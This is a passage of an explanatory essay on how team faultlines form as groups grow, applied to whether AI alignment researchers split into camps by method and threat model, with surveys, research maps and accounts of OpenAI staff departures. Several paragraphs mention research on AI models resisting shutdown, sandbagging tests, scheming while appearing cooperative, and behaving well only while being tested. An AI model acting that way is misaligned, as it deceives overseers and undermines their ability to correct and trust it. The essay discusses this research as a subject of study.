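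The team then gets a grant for experiments and hires four experimenters in Boston, who all start in the same month. Hiring date is now a third attribute, with founders scoring 0 and newcomers scoring 1. As before, theorists score 1 on discipline and everyone else scores 0, while Londoners score 1 on office and everyone else scores 0.

Two of the eight people are now theorists, so the average for discipline is 0.25. The two theorists are each 0.75 above it and the six experimenters are each 0.25 below, which gives a total variation of 2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25² = 1.5. The total for office is also 1.5, because two of the eight work in London. For hiring date, all eight people are 0.5 from the average, so the total is 2.0.

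The best split separates founders from newcomers. The founders average 0.5 on discipline and the newcomers average 0, so both groups are 0.25 from the overall average. This split therefore accounts for 8 × 0.25² = 0.5 of the variation in discipline, the same amount for office, and all of it for hiring date:

| Attribute | Total variation | Variation between founders and newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 1.5 | 0.5 |
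| Office | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Hiring date | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All three | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Fau is 3.0 / 5.0, or 0.60. Hiring date explains only part of the increase, because Fau would still be 0.56 without it.

If the team instead hires one theorist and one experimenter in each office, every attribute divides the eight people equally. Each attribute has a variation of 2.0, for a total of 6.0. Splitting the team by any one attribute accounts for all of that attribute's variation and none of the others', so Fau is 2.0 / 6.0, or 0.33.

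The score falls from 0.50 to 0.33 after this second round of hiring only because Fau has a lower minimum when there are three attributes. The founders' attributes were already completely unaligned, so the hiring didn't make the team more united. It is more useful to compare 0.60 with 0.33, since both come from eight people and three attributes. Average silhouette width shows the effect of hiring more clearly. It is 0.17 for the founders, 0.18 after the spread-out hires and 0.58 after the four Boston experimenters arrive.

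Less balanced plans fall in between:

| The four newcomers | Fau | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters in Boston, hired together | 0.60 | founders and newcomers |
| Experimenters in Boston, hired one at a time | 0.52 | Boston experimenters and everyone else |
| Experimenters, two in each office, hired together | 0.45 | founders and newcomers |
| One theorist and one experimenter in each office, hired together | 0.33 | any single attribute |

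The second row assumes that the newcomers arrive at equal intervals and that the gap between the founders and the last arrival counts as much as a difference in discipline. A different scale would change the score. When people arrive gradually, the boundary between founders and newcomers is no longer clear, and the best split now groups the founder who runs experiments in Boston with the newcomers.

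Even when all four newcomers arrive together, that founder differs from them only in hiring date, while each of the other founders differs from her in discipline, office or both. Her silhouette is −0.12 when the procedure groups her with the founders, so by this measure she is closer to the newcomers. She could connect the two groups, since she shares something important with both. She could also become the newcomers' leader in any dispute with the London office.

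The first plan would result from sensible decisions about a grant for experiments, a half-empty office and a single round of interviews. A manager probably wouldn't intend the strong faultline it produces, and the person making each decision might never consider how the three fit together.

People may also pay less attention to a team's makeup while it is small, when each hire changes it most. *Group Size and Its Impact on Diversity-Related Perceptions and Hiring Decisions* combines experiments with data on the boards of large American companies over time. It finds that decision-makers tend to overlook homogeneity in small groups and try harder to diversify larger ones, probably because a large uniform group looks unfair and invites criticism. The finding may not carry over to disciplines, because few people would call a laboratory unfair for hiring a fifth experimenter. Without outside criticism,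 teams could overlook disciplinary homogeneity even more easily.

### What else changes as a team grows

A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from four to eight raises the number of pairs from six to 28. In the study by Cummings and colleagues, a group of five would have had ten pairs and a group of 13 would have had 78.

If everyone spent half an hour a week talking to each colleague separately, this would take 1.5 hours of each person's week in a team of four, 3.5 hours in a team of eight, and 9.5 hours in a team of 20. Eventually people have to choose whom to talk to, and they will often choose those who sit nearby or understand their work. A potential division that did little harm when everybody talked to everybody can then start to affect who hears what.

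After the team hires its four Boston experimenters, 16 of its 28 pairs consist of a founder and a newcomer, and these pairs have the least shared history. Unless someone arranges for founders and newcomers to talk, the founders will probably keep consulting each other, and the newcomers will learn how the team works mainly from other newcomers.

*Effects of Team Size on Participation, Awareness, and Technology Choice* reports a survey of 109 members of geographically dispersed teams at a multinational manufacturer. It found that people in smaller teams participated more actively, felt more committed and had a better idea of the team's goals. They also knew more about their colleagues' personalities, roles and ways of communicating. Larger teams prepared meeting agendas more conscientiously, perhaps because they needed them more.

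Growth also lets a team do work that a small one can't. Scientific American's *If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small* describes research in which large scientific teams mainly developed established ideas. The article also cites many psychological studies in which output per person fell as groups grew, including Ringelmann's experiments with people pulling on a rope. Pulling a rope doesn't require people to work across disciplines, so faultlines can't be the whole reason that large research groups produce less per person.

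Team members hired at different times also differ in power. Founders usually know why the team made its early decisions, and they may control its money or have their names on its best-known papers. Newcomers may have more recent training but less say in decisions. The two groups can therefore divide over resources as well as knowledge, particularly if newcomers do most of the experiments but founders choose them.

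Most growing teams eventually create formal subteams, often by discipline. Before then, an observer would have to ask people whether they thought of the theorists as a separate group. Once the theorists have their own manager, a weekly meeting and perhaps a budget, the division is obvious. This changes how people settle disagreements, even if nobody becomes hostile. An experimenter who doubts a proof might once have asked the theorist who wrote it. Now she may tell her manager, who raises it with the theorists' manager, and the question becomes an issue between the subteams.

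*The challenges of international collaboration in conflict and health research* describes this kind of separation in a partnership that ran several workstreams across institutions and countries. One member had hoped for more links between the workstreams, but felt that "everyone is working in [their] own territory". The workstreams' leaders met on an executive board, but this evidently didn't create the links the member had hoped for. This is one interview from one project, so it doesn't show how common the experience is.

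Formal subteams are also useful because they divide responsibility for tasks, which was one of the best predictors of success in the 491 projects that Cummings and Kiesler examined. A team of 20 in which everybody is responsible for everything would probably do badly. But tasks don't have to be divided by discipline. A subteam with a theorist and an experimenter from each office would divide the work without separating the fields.

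### When part of a group leaves

Sometimes two or more members of a divided group leave together to start a new group or join another, which is called group fission. The social psychologists Claire Hart and Mark Van Vugt point out that this differs from a series of individual departures, because people who leave together take shared habits and values with them. They cite a survey which estimated that one in five North American businesses began as a breakaway from another organisation.

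In *From Fault Line to Group Fission*, Hart and Van Vugt (2006) ran three experiments with students at the University of Southampton to find out whether subgroups make a group more likely to split after a conflict or only determine who leaves with whom.

In the first study, 92 postgraduates read about a shared house with five other residents. Some read that everyone got on well, and others read about arguments over noise and housework. In some versions all five housemates were postgraduates, while in others only Andrea and Chris were, and the rest were undergraduates. Participants chose whether to stay or move to a smaller house with some of the others.

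In the versions with arguments, 88.6% of participants wanted to move out, compared with 22.9% in the peaceful ones. Having undergraduates in the house had no clear effect on whether they wanted to leave, even though postgraduates in a pilot study had complained about undergraduates' noise and cleaning. But it strongly affected whom they would take with them. When they had to name two housemates, 80% chose Andrea and Chris if those two were the only other postgraduates, compared with 14% if everybody was a postgraduate. Choosing at random would give 10%, because five people can form ten pairs.

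In the second experiment, each of 104 students sat at a computer as part of a group of six and received £3 in each of six sessions, which they could keep or invest. If at least four people invested, everyone would get a £5 bonus; otherwise, the investors would lose their money. The experimenters told some participants that their tastes and opinions resembled those of the whole group, and told others that theirs resembled those of only two members. They also invented the results, so that the group got the bonus either twice or four times.

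When the group had mostly failed, 51.9% of participants wanted to split into two groups of three, compared with 9.6% when it had mostly succeeded. Subgroups again had no clear effect on whether participants wanted to split, but they had a very large effect on whom participants chose as partners. Among participants who supposedly resembled two members, 84.3% picked those two, compared with 7.5% of those who supposedly resembled everybody.

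In a third experiment, 46 students also learned who had invested. Two members usually invested, and the other three usually kept their money. In the subgroup condition, participants supposedly resembled the two investors. Subgroups still made no clear difference to the wish to split, even though the free riders all belonged to the other side, which should have made people most likely to want to leave. Subgroups did affect the choice of partners. When the two reliable investors were also the similar ones, 69.6% of participants chose them, compared with 21.7% when everyone was similar.

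Hart and Van Vugt concluded that conflict makes groups split and that subgroups determine where they split. The claim about where groups split is very well supported, because the effect was large in all three experiments. The claim that subgroups don't make a split more likely is less secure, because the third experiment had only 23 people in each condition and was probably too small to detect a difference of 20 percentage points.

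The second experiment also contains a hint that subgroups could cause splits indirectly. Participants invested in 73% of sessions when they resembled the whole group but in only 57% when they resembled two members. This couldn't affect the group's results, because the experimenters had made those up. In a real game, if six people each invested 73% of the time, independently of one another, at least four of them would invest in about 80% of sessions. At 57%, at least four would invest in only about 48%. Groups with subgroups would have failed more often, and failure is what made people want to leave.

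Participants in the third experiment invested in 85% of sessions after the split, compared with 63% before. This is limited evidence that a divided group is better off breaking up. The participants had chosen their new partners, and no group stayed at six for comparison, so the smaller size may not have caused the increase. They were also students grouped with strangers, so they had much less to lose from a split than researchers do. A scientist who leaves with two colleagues may lose her data, her equipment and the people whose skills complement her own.

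If the results do apply to research teams, the hiring calculation may be more useful for predicting who would leave together than whether anyone will leave. After a bad enough conflict, the four newcomers in Boston would be an obvious group to leave together, possibly with the founder who runs experiments there. A team that had spread its hires across both disciplines and offices could have an equally bad conflict, but who would leave together would be harder to guess.

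### Following a team as it grows

Nobody joined an existing group in these experiments, and the studies of real research groups mostly compare different groups. Cummings and colleagues followed each group's output for years but estimated the effect of size by comparing larger groups with smaller ones. A group that starts with 13 people may differ in many ways from a group of five that grows to 13. The five founders already know each other when newcomers arrive, and they may keep privileges that nobody has in a group that started with 13.

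Researchers who observe a single organisation for longer can describe such changes but can't separate their causes. Maglaughlin and colleagues (2005) observed meetings and conducted repeated interviews over five years to find what helped or hindered collaboration at an interdisciplinary centre with about 35 faculty members and 70 students at five universities. Because they studied only one centre, they couldn't tell how the same people would have worked together if it had recruited differently.

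The missing study would follow many research teams from when they were small and record every hire, including the newcomer's discipline, office and starting date. Researchers would regularly ask members whether they saw subgroups and whom they had talked to, and would measure the team's work separately. They could then check whether people started to report a division after a round of hiring that strengthened the faultline, and whether this happened before the team's work got worse. They would also have to keep in touch with people who left, because the most divided teams might break up before the study ended.

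## Whether alignment researchers form camps with different threat models

Method and threat model would form a faultline among alignment researchers only if the researchers clustered by method, held different threat models, and tended to share a threat model with people who used the same method. The first two conditions could hold without the third. An interpretability team might include some people who expect models to hide their goals and others who mainly fear misuse, and both could find people on the evaluation team who agreed with them. Like the crossed team, these researchers would disagree a lot but have no obvious line along which to split.

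Alignment researchers cluster by method, and their threat models differ. It is much less clear whether those who share a method also share a threat model, because people who survey threat models rarely record their respondents' methods.

### Maps of the field and lists of teams

The most detailed recent map is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to the end of November 2025. Its compilers went through every alignment paper on a large preprint server and every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. They sorted about 800 links into research agendas, meaning sets of work with similar methods or aims, or by the same circle of people.

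Interpretability, evaluation and theory each have their own heading. Adding up the outputs listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* gives a rough idea of their sizes:

| Heading | Agendas | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 |
| Evaluation | 12 | 183 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 |

These totals are slightly too high because some papers appear under more than one agenda. They also leave out much of the field. Dividing alignment into three camps omits the largest group on the map, the people who adjust models' behaviour during and after training, mostly at AI companies. Arb Research estimates that this group has more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense", compared with 100 to 200 for the largest interpretability agenda.

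The main companies also separate some of their safety staff by method. In Arb Research's lists, Anthropic has one team for interpretability, another for alignment evaluations and a third for stress-testing its alignment methods. Google DeepMind has one team for interpretability and two that run evaluations. OpenAI's interpretability team belongs to a larger group called Safety Systems, and its Preparedness team is separate. People on the same team therefore share a method, a manager and probably weekly meetings. This creates a dormant faultline between teams whatever their members think about the risks from AI, and it would be stronger if the people on each side also shared a threat model.

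None of these three companies has a team with "theory" in its name, though Google DeepMind's Causal Incentives Working Group comes close. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does include theory in its research agenda, and its *Learning Theory* describes one area, how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. If most theorists work outside the big companies, divisions by method would also partly match divisions by employer, but the team lists are too incomplete to establish this.

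The boundaries between methods are also fairly loose. Arb Research lists Jacob Steinhardt under both post-training and an interpretability agenda aimed at extracting information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who mostly do interpretability, wrote a paper on why models sometimes resist being shut down, which evaluation researchers also study. At AISI, Joseph Bloom and colleagues looked inside models for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Their work combines interpretability and evaluation, but a staff list would show only one of the two.

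The map in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* has weaknesses. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and say they aren't specialists in most of them. Someone from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, commented that three of the titles listed for the company seemed to have been made up by a language model. A postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI drew a different map in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, and expected it to be biased towards the areas they knew best. Anyone who sorts papers under headings will end up with groups, whether or not the people who wrote the papers see themselves as belonging to them.

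There is less evidence on how fast these groups are growing. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, but an estimate for one year can't show a trend. Even a count of new hires wouldn't show whether camps are forming, because ten new interpretability researchers with varied threat models would enlarge their group without making its views more alike.

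### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship is a more direct sign of separation than a map, because it shows who worked together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Safety here covers topics such as deceptive behaviour and extinction, and ethics covers present harms such as biased decisions. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

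If these authors had chosen collaborators at random, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a field. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within a field to 90.7%.

The figure of 83.1% may exaggerate the separation, however. Half of the authors with at least two papers (2,328 of 4,564) had used terms from both fields, and it isn't obvious how the calculation treats them. Safety authors had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics authors had 68.2%. If there are only two groups, those shares give an overall figure of 83.1%, because a collaboration across the divide lowers both groups' shares but counts only once in the total. So Roytburg and Miller probably either assigned each mixed author to one side or left them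 all out, which would remove the people most likely to connect the fields.

The divide between safety and ethics is also different from the one between interpretability, evaluation and theory. Roytburg and Miller count interpretability as safety research, and most work on evaluating models for deception or proving theorems about superintelligent agents would also count. Safety researchers who rarely collaborate with ethics researchers could still collaborate widely across these three areas.

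Someone could apply the same method to the three kinds of alignment work, but would have to change the sample. Roytburg and Miller used only conference papers, sensibly excluding preprints to avoid, for example, counting a paper twice. Alignment theorists often publish on forums rather than at conferences, so this sample would miss many of them and could make the rest look more isolated than they are.

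Their comparison of the two fields offers one hint about threat models. Both ethics and safety researchers want to know why an opaque model produced its output, but apparently for different reasons. Ethics researchers study transparency so that people affected by automated decisions can understand them, while safety researchers study interpretability partly to check whether a model is hiding something.

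### How far threat models differ

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 prominent safety and governance researchers which routes to an existential catastrophe they thought most likely (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Seventy-five researchers replied, a response rate of 56%, which is high for this kind of survey.

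Researchers were asked to assume that AI had caused such a catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible scenarios. On average, they gave about 26% to war and misuse combined and about 25% to "other" scenarios. The remaining half or so went to scenarios in which AI systems take control, which people usually associate with alignment research. These averages don't show how much individuals disagreed. They would be the same if every researcher had divided the probability this way, or if half were certain of a takeover and the other half were certain of something else.

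The scenarios also weren't mutually exclusive, which is partly why *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* advises taking the results "with a grain of salt". A misaligned system might start a war, for instance, and two researchers who expected this could have put it in different categories.

A more recent survey covers AI experts in general. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. He found two clusters of beliefs. In one, people saw future AI as a tool that they could always switch off, and thought others exaggerated the risks. In the other, they saw it as an agent that might develop drives of its own. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Four of them bear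 on threat models:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

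Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

The last statement comes closest to a threat model, and the three groups answered it similarly. They disagreed far more about how serious the danger is and whether people could stop it. So a survey can find a wide gap in concern between two professions but little difference in how they think an AI system would come to misbehave.

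The figures for safety researchers are very uncertain. All nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Field didn't separate them by research area, and he hardly could have with so few. His clusters mainly divide people who worry about AI from people who don't, and nearly all alignment researchers would be in the first group.

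The closest look at disagreement inside one alignment group comes from DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control and kill everyone, had published a list of 43 reasons for pessimism. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022), eight members of the team rated their agreement with those reasons.

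They mostly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. They also agreed that a model trained on a goal may end up pursuing another one, and that an agent with a goal would naturally tend to resist correction. Most rejected the claim that safety requires a "pivotal act", a single drastic step by a small group to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. They were divided on many of the other arguments. Not every rating came with a published comment, but those that did give an idea of the range:

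| Argument | Ratings that came with comments |
|---|---|
| Weak or narrow AI won't be enough to make the world safe | 2 agreed, 3 disagreed |
| Nobody knows how to give a model particular inner properties or check for them | 3 agreed or mostly agreed, 2 mostly disagreed |
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | 3 were unclear, 1 mostly disagreed |
| Many problems will appear only above some level of intelligence | 1 mostly agreed, 1 was unsure, 1 mostly disagreed |
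| An AI's thinking will be utterly alien | 1 agreed, 2 were unclear, 1 disagreed |

The team traced these disagreements to a few underlying questions, such as whether AI capabilities will increase smoothly, whether developers will know how capable their models are, and whether AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes good at deception. Researchers who expect it to become useful first can plan to have AI systems do much of that research, while those who expect deception first have to worry about whether to believe what the systems report.

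Eight people from one team in 2022 can't represent the field in 2026. The ratings are also hard to interpret because people often agreed with an argument but not with its implications for risk. The team later noted this and wished it had collected two scores. Even so, the poll shows that people who choose to work together on alignment, and who agree that the danger is real, can disagree about much of how it would arise.

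Researchers also disagree about whether severe misalignment is likely. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, most people in AI safety think that AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless developers make a huge effort to prevent it. His guest Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, sees "no particularly compelling argument" that this will happen by default, but he thinks it is plausible enough to justify a lot of work on prevention.

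Another threat model puts less weight on misalignment. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the ability to create dangerous technologies more easily. He worries that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Someone who accepts this might object to an interpretability project and a training project for the same reason, so the disagreement wouldn't divide researchers by method.

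### Whether method and threat model coincide

The DeepMind poll could have helped answer this question, but the team anonymized the answers by sorting the ratings for each argument from agreement to disagreement, so a column in the table doesn't correspond to a person. Suppose four of the eight people agreed with one argument and four agreed with another. If they were the same four people, the team would be divided into two consistent sides. If only two people agreed with both, the two disagreements would cut across each other, like discipline and office in the crossed team. The published table would look the same either way, and it doesn't include anyone's method.

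*My research agenda and work*, by a researcher trained in computational neuroscience, gives the clearest reason to expect a link between alignment researchers' methods and their assumptions about future AI. It divides most alignment research into experiments on current systems and theory about idealised agents. Experimenters implicitly assume that the AI we need to align will resemble today's, while theorists assume that nobody knows what it will look like, so they have to solve the problem in general. If a method makes sense only under certain assumptions, we would expect its users to hold those assumptions more often than other researchers do.

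But people also choose methods for other reasons. A mathematician may work on theory because she is good at it, and an engineer may join an evaluation team because it was hiring. The author acknowledges "many notable exceptions" to the division. Two experimenters can also share the assumption that future AI will resemble today's models and still disagree about whether those models are likely to deceive anyone.

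Some older survey results show that beliefs vary with field. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey that Müller and Bostrom conducted between 2012 and 2014 with 550 people who had some claim to expertise in AI. Those in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at about 7%. These results seem to link method to beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is, but they don't cover how it would happen. The respondents also weren't alignment researchers, and people who thought the subject was silly may not have replied.

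Arb Research's map addresses the question more directly, because its compilers guessed which "target case" many of the agendas are designed for: average, pessimistic or worst. Roughly, work aimed at the average case may be enough if alignment is fairly easy, while work aimed at the worst case is supposed to help even if alignment is extremely hard. If researchers who share a method also shared a threat model, most interpretability agendas should have the same target case.

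Alignment researchers do not form camps with different threat models. Two versions of a map of research agendas by Arb Research assign four of nine interpretability agendas to the worst case, two to the pessimistic case, two to the average case and one to a mixture. Reverse-engineering a model's internal algorithm is in the worst-case group, while steering a model by adjusting its internal activity is in the average-case group. Agendas that work on a model from the outside are also spread over all three cases. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning is in the average-case group, and studying how narrow training can make a model broadly malicious is in the pessimistic group.

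*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also lists 13 problems and gives its compilers' guesses about which ones each agenda would help with if it succeeded. It links 29 agendas to the problem of goals that go wrong in new situations, and 26 to the problem of a superintelligence being able to fool its human supervisors. Those 26 cover very different kinds of work, including reverse engineering, monitoring written reasoning and reinforcement learning.

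This is evidence against a simple match between method and threat model, but it describes agendas, not people. Two colleagues might both do reverse engineering, one because she expects the worst and the other because he finds neural networks fascinating. The codes are also guesses by non-specialists. The compilers could have missed real links between method and threat model, or created links that don't exist among researchers if they inferred the target case partly from the method.

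Joint publications also suggest that people with different methods can at least agree on a common description of the risks. Vika Krakovna's 2022 collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* includes a post on clarifying AI risk with eight authors. Five of them also contributed to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), whose 30 authors include Nanda and Rajamanoharan from interpretability as well as people who work on training and oversight. However, people sign joint papers for many reasons, and a paper acceptable to all 30 may leave out what they disagree about most.

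### Disputes over what each method can establish

Much of the published criticism of each method comes from people who use it, although some of the fiercest comes from other camps. If the camps had different threat models, you might expect the fiercest criticism to come from those other camps.

The argument for interpretability starts from the worry that a model could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. In the DeepMind poll, one person agreed that behaviour alone can't reveal what a model is hiding, but added that interpretability tools could.

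Critics reply that the tools aren't good enough and may not become so in time. One respondent in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* was impressed by the field's progress but thought it was still far from understanding most of what happens inside a model. Another difficulty is that training a model to stop showing signs of bad intentions may teach it to hide those signs. One person said it was important to be careful about this, while another wasn't sure how much it would matter in practice.

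By 2025, interpretability researchers also disagreed with each other. One side wants to reverse-engineer models. In Arb Research's summary of the case, someone with a model's "circuit diagram" could predict what it would do in new situations and check its goals with high confidence. The other side favours what it calls pragmatic interpretability, using simpler tools on specific safety problems and finding out quickly whether they help. Arb Research lists a statement of this position by Nanda and colleagues among the critiques of reverse engineering.

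Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret, and made research on them a lower priority. A faultline index that treats interpretability as one category would put both sides of this argument in the same subgroup.

Evaluation researchers have also acknowledged the limits of their work. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) considers how test results could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Scheming means covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to cooperate. One possible argument is that a model lacks the ability to scheme, so its developers needn't establish whether it is inclined to. According to the paper, researchers had not yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions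 behind such arguments.

Others object to what evaluators conclude when a model misbehaves. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, says that scheming requires intent, so a model has to do it of its own accord. Orallo also criticises papers in which someone tries a prompt, gets a bad result and presents it as a discovery. He wants to know how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it.

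Evaluators can answer that an early example is useful even if they had to look for it. One of the DeepMind respondents suggested deliberately finding examples of dangerous behaviour in weaker systems, because some problems might otherwise first appear in systems powerful enough to do serious damage. On this view, an artificial test shows what could happen and lets people practise responding, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour will occur.

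Researchers who share a threat model could still have this dispute. Mayne and an evaluator could agree about how likely AI systems are to deceive people but disagree about whether a particular experiment demonstrates it. They may also mean different things by "scheming", much as the theorist and the experimenter meant different things by "fast". If one means behaviour that a researcher can produce and the other means a plan the model forms by itself, they have a representational gap, and rerunning the experiment won't close it. Orallo also asks for a mechanism, the kind of explanation that interpretability researchers try to provide, so his criticism could bring the two kinds of work closer together.

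The dispute over theory is probably the one most closely connected to threat models. Theorists can argue that experiments on current models may miss the most dangerous problems, because those problems will appear only in more capable systems. If so, evidence from today's models could be falsely reassuring. Experimenters can reply that many problems will show up earlier in milder forms, and that a theory of idealised agents may not describe the systems companies build. The DeepMind respondents disagreed on this point even though they all belonged to one team. Across the field, researchers' views on it may therefore well depend on their methods, but it could also divide experimenters from each other.

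### How to measure the coincidence

None of these surveys, polls or maps links individual alignment researchers' methods to their threat models. Making that link would require asking the same people about both.

Researchers would first report how they divide their working time among interpretability, evaluation, theory and other work, so that someone like Bloom isn't forced into one category. They would then divide 100 points among scenarios that don't overlap, so that a war started by a misaligned system, for example, belongs in only one of them. Scenarios leave out some of the reasoning, so the survey should also include the questions that divided the DeepMind team, such as whether AI systems will develop useful abilities before they become dangerously deceptive.

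The study would need far more than eight people. Suppose a team has four interpretability researchers and four evaluation researchers, and four of the eight hold threat model A while the other four hold B. There are 70 ways to choose which four hold A. In two of them, the threat models match the two research groups exactly, so chance alone would produce a perfect match one time in 35. In 34 of the 70, at least three of the four interpretability researchers share a threat model. A manager who noticed this might conclude that the team had camps, but it would happen by chance almost half the time.

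A difference between group averages wouldn't be enough to show that alignment researchers form camps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers estimate the share of risk that comes from misalignment. The averages are 70% for theorists, 60% for interpretability researchers and 50% for evaluation researchers, with equally many people in each group. If individual answers within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, their variance is 400. The variance between the three averages is (10² + 0² + 10²) / 3, or about 67. Research method then explains 67 / 467, or 14%, of the total variation. Theorists and evaluation researchers would differ by 20 points on average, but most of the variation would be among researchers who use the same method.

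The analyst could test whether a figure such as 14% could be due to chance by shuffling the method labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data gave a result at least as large. Roytburg and Miller used this kind of test on their co-authorship network. The analyst should also shuffle labels only within each organisation, since colleagues may share both a method and a threat model simply because they work at the same place.

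The survey should also ask what people believe about each other, because perceptions determine whether a faultline is active. Evaluation researchers might assume that all theorists expect a sudden takeover when only a third of them do. The link between specialty and threat model would then be weak, even though people believed it was strong. To check for this, the survey could ask each person to guess how the other groups answered and compare the guesses with the real answers.

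Finally, the study should begin before people join a team. A new employee who already shares her future colleagues' threat model may have chosen the method because of it, while one who adopts it during her first year may have learned it from them. Fellowships that train people for alignment research would be a convenient place to start, since not all their members have settled on a method. An outside organisation would have to hold the answers, because in a team of eight a job title and one unusual opinion could identify someone. The poll at DeepMind avoided this risk by separating answers from respondents, but a study of how people's attributes coincide has to keep them linked. Such overlap matters most for threat models because, in studies of other teams, faultlines in beliefs about the task had some of the most negative associations with how well members worked together.

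## What divisions do to coordination in alignment organisations

Most of the well-documented splits at OpenAI were between safety staff and company leaders, rather than between interpretability researchers and evaluators or theorists. They are therefore weak evidence about camps within alignment research, but they show how hard it is to tell a disagreement about safety from a struggle over money, control or credit.

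### The departures that founded Anthropic

In late 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Both later criticised OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2025).

The usual explanation is that they thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, and Dario Amodei's notes from the time give this some support. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, he wanted a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. Under it, if another company came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would have to stop competing and give that company its resources. The clause was his main safety demand when Microsoft was negotiating its 2019 investment. An investor would have reason to dislike it, since its money could end up helping a competitor.

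Personal conflict could also explain the departures, which To Vima attributes partly to "personal wounds". The Decoder describes a fight over control of the language-model projects. Amodei was central to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early versions of the models behind ChatGPT, and apparently tried to limit the influence of Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. Amodei also felt that colleagues denied him recognition and left him out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. Both accounts seem to rest on the same Wall Street Journal reporting, so they don't confirm each other.

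These explanations are compatible. Someone who believes a technology is dangerous has a special reason to care who controls it, and a fight over control soon becomes personal. But none of the explanations involves different kinds of alignment work. Amodei had helped build the models he was worried about, and several of the people who left had worked on them with him. This roughly fits Hart and Van Vugt's experiments, in which existing ties strongly affected whom participants wanted to leave with.

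### Teams that OpenAI closed or merged

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. According to the technology site TNW, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

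Leike described the division as one between safety and products. A fight over the company's leadership could also explain Sutskever's departure. He had said in 2023 that Altman shouldn't be the one with his finger on the button for AGI, and Altman then lost his job and regained it within about a week. Competition for computing power is another possible explanation. A team with a claim to a fifth of it competes with everyone who wants to train or run a product, even if they all agree about the risks.

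Other safety staff left too. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate that nearly half of those working on AGI safety had gone by August. The estimate comes from a researcher who had himself left, and it depends on whom he counted. Altman later explained the departures by saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The remark is vague, but it suggests a difference in outlook as well as competition for resources.

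OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company had created Mission Alignment to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, although TNW calls the team the successor to Superalignment. Mission Alignment's seven employees all moved to other teams. Its closure is therefore weak evidence of how technical alignment researchers get on with each other.

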